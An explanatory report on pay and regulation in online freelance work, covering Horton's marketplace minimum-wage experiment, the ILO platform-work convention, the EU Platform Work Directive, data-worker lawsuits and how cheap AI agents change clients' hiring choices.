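A few dozen interviews can show that something happens and how, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. The conversation with Israt establishes that some clients use AI as a bargaining argument. Hasan found that 21 of 30 participants used AI, but even in a random sample that share would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and these participants were mostly students from the researcher's networks. The Nairobi and Bangladeshi interviews took place a year apart, so differences between them may reflect improvements in AI tools as much as differences between the countries.

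Both researchers looked for active freelancers, so they missed people who had already given up and newcomers who never won a job. Suppose 30 of 100 freelancers quit because they ran out of work, and 55 of the 70 who remain feel confident about adapting. A survey of those still active would report 79% confidence, the same as in Nairobi, but as few as 55 of the original 100 may have felt that way. Some people who quit may instead have found better local jobs, but a researcher would have to contact them to find out. Liu and colleagues' figures for individual freelancers have the same gap, because they include only people who bid both before and after ChatGPT's release.

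Neither interview study estimates how many people in Kenya or Bangladesh live on online work. On the marketplace Liu and colleagues studied, 92% of freelancers came from developing economies. Freelancers who were actively earning made an average of $493 a month, so a 20.8% loss would cost them about $1,230 a year. Of the 30 people Hasan interviewed, 18 partly or entirely supported their families.

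## A minimum wage experiment and the laws on platform work

A designer who sells logos for $1 can't raise her price alone, because other designers would undercut her. A minimum rate for all designers might help, but only if clients kept hiring. *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton, 2017) describes an experiment in which a large online marketplace tested this by randomly assigning clients different minimum wages to pay.

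### The floors and the results

The experiment covered 159,656 hourly jobs, each the first that a client posted during the period.

| Minimum hourly wage | Job posts |
|---|---|
| None | 121,704 |
| $2 | 12,442 |
| $3 | 12,705 |
| $4 | 12,805 |

A freelancer who bid below the job's minimum saw a message that she had to raise her bid, but not by how much. If the message had included the minimum, many bids would have landed on exactly $3 or $4 and clients might have noticed. Neither freelancers nor clients knew about the experiment. Freelancers learned of a minimum only at the last step of applying, so they had little reason to give up, and the number of applicants per job didn't differ detectably between groups.

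A $4 hourly minimum makes no difference to a programmer who charges $30. Horton therefore looked separately at about 34,000 posts that a formula predicted would pay $5 an hour or less, based on their category, title and required skills. Many were for administrative work such as data entry and web research, where the typical wage without a minimum was just under $4. The table shows the effects of the $4 minimum.

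| | All jobs | Jobs expected to pay $5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that led to a hire | 35% to 33% | 38% to 34% |
| Hourly pay of the person hired | +15% | Nearly +40% |
| Hours worked per filled job | About −5% | More than −25% |
| Hired person's average pay on earlier jobs | Slightly higher | About +15% |

The $3 floor reduced hiring for the low-paid jobs by only about 5%, but hours per filled job fell by more than 25%. The online appendix to the published version, Horton (2025), gives average hours for all posts, including those that led to no hire. Low-paid posts without a minimum produced an average of 34 hours of work, and the three floors reduced this by 18% to 37%.

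### Why hours fell more than hiring

A client usually wants a finished job and doesn't care how many hours it takes. Suppose two freelancers bid to enter 1,000 records. One asks for $2.50 an hour and enters 50 records an hour, and the other asks for $4.40 an hour and enters 80.

| | Slower freelancer | Faster freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 20 | 12.5 |
| Total cost with no minimum | $50 | $55 |
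| Total cost with a $3 minimum | $60 | $55 |

With a minimum wage, the client hires the faster freelancer instead of the slower one. The client still hires one person, but hours fall by 37.5% and hourly pay rises by 76%, while the client's bill rises by only 10%. A client who valued the finished work at $52 would hire nobody with the minimum in place.

Horton's data fit this explanation. Under the $4 floor, clients with low-paid jobs chose people who had earned about 15% more per hour in the past. If those people also worked 15% faster, they would need 13% fewer hours, about half of the fall. Some of the rest may have come from clients cutting their projects down to save money. Better pay might also have made people work harder, but Horton cites a field experiment in a similar setting that found no such effect.

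Average hours could also have fallen because the longest jobs went unfilled, without anyone working faster. But hours fell sharply in administrative jobs with a $3 minimum, where hiring hardly changed. In the published appendix, Horton tests the worst case, in which every unfilled administrative job would have been among the longest, and finds that this explains less than a third of the fall.

The $4 floor also moved some low-paid work between countries. The share of hires from the United States rose from 7% to about 10%, while Bangladesh's fell from 21% to about 18%. The shares of India and the Philippines didn't change detectably. Most of the switching was therefore between slower and faster freelancers within a country, which data on nationality alone would not have shown.

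### Who gained and who lost

For low-paid jobs under the $4 floor, multiplying the changes in pay, hours and hiring gives a rough estimate of freelancers' total earnings:

1.40 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.95

Freelancers as a group earned about 5% less for roughly a third fewer hours. Faster freelancers won jobs at good rates, while slower ones lost jobs they wanted. If the same people had both earned slightly less and worked far fewer hours, the change could have been good for them, since they could have spent the extra time on other work.

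Some freelancers received more than they would normally have charged. Horton measured the markup of each person's pay over the standard rate on their profile, and found that the $4 minimum raised it by as much as 25 percentage points in low-paid work. Newcomers were not detectably worse off, though more than 90% of the people hired already had experience on the site, with or without a minimum.

### A $3 minimum for everyone

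After the experiment, the marketplace announced a general minimum of $3 an hour and introduced it about two and a half months later. Horton compared the weeks before and after with the same weeks a year earlier. Hired workers' pay rose by 10% to 15%, their hours fell by about 6%, and clients again chose workers with higher past wages.

A larger share of posts led to a hire, but this doesn't necessarily mean that hiring improved, because clients were also posting fewer low-paid jobs and unposted jobs don't count as unfilled. Administrative work's share of all posts fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points, although that share also changes for other reasons. The abstract of the published version, Horton (2025), reports a large reduction in posts for jobs that the minimum would have affected. The experiment could not have detected this reduction, because clients had already posted their jobs when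 they were assigned a minimum.

Freelancers who had been asking for between $2 and $3 had to raise their bids. Before the change, about 1.5% of their applications won a job, and this fell by about one percentage point. Suppose one of them sends 100 applications for 20-hour jobs. At $2.50 an hour, she would have expected

1.5 jobs × 20 hours × $2.50 = $75

With the minimum, she expects

0.5 jobs × 20 hours × $3 = $30

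These results cover only the first two weeks. The affected freelancers showed no sign of leaving the site, but two weeks is too short to tell. Freelancers who had already been charging a little over $3 saw no detectable change.

Horton doesn't name the marketplace. Upwork's minimum today is also $3 an hour, according to its *Our minimum hourly and fixed price rates*. For a fixed-price job, the minimum is $5 in total, unless the client requires a set number of hours. A freelancer who agrees to a $5 job and spends ten hours on it earns 50 cents an hour without breaking the rule. Horton found no increase in fixed-price posts by clients who had faced a minimum in the experiment, but those clients hadn't been told about it.

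### The new international convention

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193, covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and it covers the self-employed.

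The International Labour Organization's 2026 convention on platform work should cover sites like Upwork, which use software to rank applicants and handle payment. De Stefano (2026) writes in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that it would not cover a site that only displays adverts. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, tends to read the text broadly.

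Governments that ratify the convention must make sure platforms pay workers on time and in full, explain deductions, and give written reasons on request for important automated decisions against them. A worker whose account is suspended can ask for a review. Workers can also leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in serious and imminent danger. De Stefano argues that this right could protect an online worker exposed to harmful content, which would be relevant to people who label violent or sexual material.

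The convention guarantees a minimum wage only to platform workers who are employees, and only where the country has one. Governments only have to "give consideration" to a minimum wage for the self-employed. Whether someone is an employee depends mainly on the facts of the work, so a worker whose contract calls her a freelancer may still be an employee.

For work across borders, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" apply, but national laws and other agreements can provide otherwise. Each government applies the convention to workers in its territory and to platforms operating there. If the Philippines ratified the convention, its authorities and courts would therefore enforce the rights of a freelancer there who works for a client in Ohio. They might struggle to enforce a decision against a US website with no office or assets in the country. The ILO acknowledges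 in *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* that governments will need to cooperate.

The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect a year after two countries register their ratifications, so June 2027 is the earliest possible date, and it will bind only the countries that ratify it. Within days of the vote, a Philippine labour group called for ratification (Ecaldre, 2026, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*), and unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their government in September (BWI's *Mauritius*). The US law firm Littler, which represents employers, expects dozens of countries to ratify but thinks the United States is unlikely to (*ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*).

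### The EU directive and its missed deadline

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave the 27 member states until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws. Only four met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries tagged in a Hungarian article on the same news, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

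The directive makes it easier for people to prove that they are employees. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. Authorities can also start this process themselves, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*.

A courier whose app sets the price and the route has a strong claim to employee status. An Upwork freelancer who sets her own price and chooses her clients has a weaker one, although screenshots taken every ten minutes are some evidence of control. She may benefit more from the directive's rules on automated management, which require platforms to explain how automated systems evaluate people's work and allow only a human to decide to suspend or dismiss someone.

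The directive protects people who work in the EU, wherever the client or platform is based. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that platforms must declare work, including cross-border work, in the country where it is done. They must also tell that country's authorities how many people work through them and on what terms, according to Digital Policy Alert.

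| Freelancer and client | ILO convention | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer in the Philippines, client in Ohio | Applies if the Philippines ratifies, from June 2027 at the earliest | Doesn't apply |
| Freelancer in the Philippines, client in Germany | The same | Doesn't apply |
| Freelancer in Italy, client in Ohio | Applies if Italy ratifies, from June 2027 at the earliest | Applies through Italian law |

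A German company that sends its data work to Manila therefore has no new obligations to the people there under the directive. This matters because most online freelance work is done outside the EU.

National labour authorities and courts will enforce the new laws. In countries that missed the deadline, freelancers generally can't use the directive against a private platform until a national law exists. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million last year for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

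Regulators already have some power over platforms. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems, and that Spain is seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from the delivery company Glovo. Both companies have large local operations that a regulator can act against, but a foreign marketplace whose workers all work from home may not.

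### Lawsuits by data workers and a tax on outsourcing

In the United States, workers who train AI have sued over their employment status. A former worker sued Scale AI in California in December 2024, and another sued Surge AI there in May 2025. Both alleged that the company had misclassified workers as independent contractors and so denied them wages they were owed. If such a case ends in a settlement, the workers may be paid, but the court doesn't decide whether other data workers are employees.

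These workers could cite the time limits and tracking software described earlier as evidence that the company controls their work, while the company could point to their freedom to choose when to log in and to work for competitors. Where there is a chain of subcontractors, a worker may also have to show which company is her employer. Convention 193 requires governments to divide responsibility between the platform and the intermediaries if they allow such chains.

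Some US politicians want to discourage hiring abroad. In September 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio introduced the HIRE Act, which would charge US companies a 25% tax on payments to foreign people or firms for work that benefits US consumers. If Congress hasn't passed the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be introduced again.

If the tax applied to a $200 job done by a freelancer in Manila, the client would owe another $50. A minimum wage also raises the client's cost, but the extra money goes to whichever freelancer gets the job. The tax goes to the government, and the freelancer may have to lower her price to keep the client. The tax would also affect a programmer who earns $50 an hour, well above a $3 minimum wage.

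### Do pay floors and employment status help?

Supporters of minimum wages argue that employers often have enough power over pay that they can pay more without cutting jobs. In *Turnover, Prices, and Reallocation*, Zipperer gives other reasons why a minimum wage can raise low-paid workers' incomes. Fewer of them quit, which saves employers money. Businesses pass some of the cost on to customers, and workers move to firms that pay better.

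Little of this applies to Horton's marketplace. The typical contract lasted about a week, so clients had little to gain from keeping workers longer. Clients moved to better-paid workers, rather than low-paid workers moving to better-paying clients. The large fall in hours also suggests that most clients had good alternatives to the cheapest freelancers. The case for a minimum wage is probably stronger on Mechanical Turk, where clients set the price and workers hardly respond when it drops.

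The main objection to a wage floor is that it shuts out people whose only advantage is a low price. The experiment supports this objection, especially for those who had been asking for less than the minimum. The same dollar amount is also worth much more in some countries than in others. In Bangladesh, $4 an hour may be a good wage, while in the United States it is far below the legal minimum for employees. Setting the floor by the laws of the freelancer's country would avoid this problem, but a government that raised its floor alone could lose work to its neighbours.

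Still, a higher wage for fewer hours isn't always bad. If a freelancer who loses a $2.50 job can find local work at $2.40, she loses little, and the person hired in her place may gain much more. She is harmed most if she has no other work. Horton's data don't include what people earned outside the marketplace, so they can't show which case was more common.

The experiment is weaker evidence about employment status, which involves much more than a minimum wage. An employee may also get sick pay, injury insurance and protection from sudden dismissal, and a freelancer might accept fewer jobs in return for these. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers in the EU is wrongly classified as self-employed. In a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, hourly pay after costs was under €4, roughly one-third of the French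 minimum wage.

Employment also has fixed costs, such as registration and payroll, that are hard to justify for a $20 job lasting an afternoon. A labelling vendor that sets shifts and keeps people for months could absorb them much more easily. The case for employee status is therefore weakest for a freelancer with ten clients a month and strongest for workers like Sama's labellers, who already had salaries and supervisors, and for contractors who do similar work under similar control.

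### What a cheap AI alternative would change

Clients in the experiment could pay more, hire someone faster or give up on the job. Many can now use AI too. Suppose an AI agent could enter the 1,000 records in the earlier example for $52, including the cost of checking them. With no minimum, the client would still hire the slower freelancer for $50. With a $3 minimum, the client would use the agent, because even the faster freelancer costs $55. Paid hours would then fall from 20 to only those spent on checking, rather than to 12.5.

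If the agent cost $10, the client would use it with or without a minimum. If the job required phoning town halls and the agent couldn't do that, the result would be the same as in Horton's experiment. A minimum therefore does the most harm where AI costs slightly more than the cheapest freelancers, and as AI gets cheaper, different jobs will fall into that range.

Freelancers' own use of AI has the opposite effect. If the slower freelancer used a tool that let her enter 200 records an hour, she would finish in five hours and could charge $8 an hour, or $40 in total. A $3 minimum wouldn't affect her, and she would be cheaper than the agent. Hourly minimums may therefore push clients towards freelancers who use AI well, just as they pushed clients towards faster typists.

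A marketplace could measure these effects by repeating the experiment, but it would need to tell clients the minimum wage before they wrote a post. The original design counted only jobs that clients had already posted, so it would miss any clients who use AI instead of posting a job.
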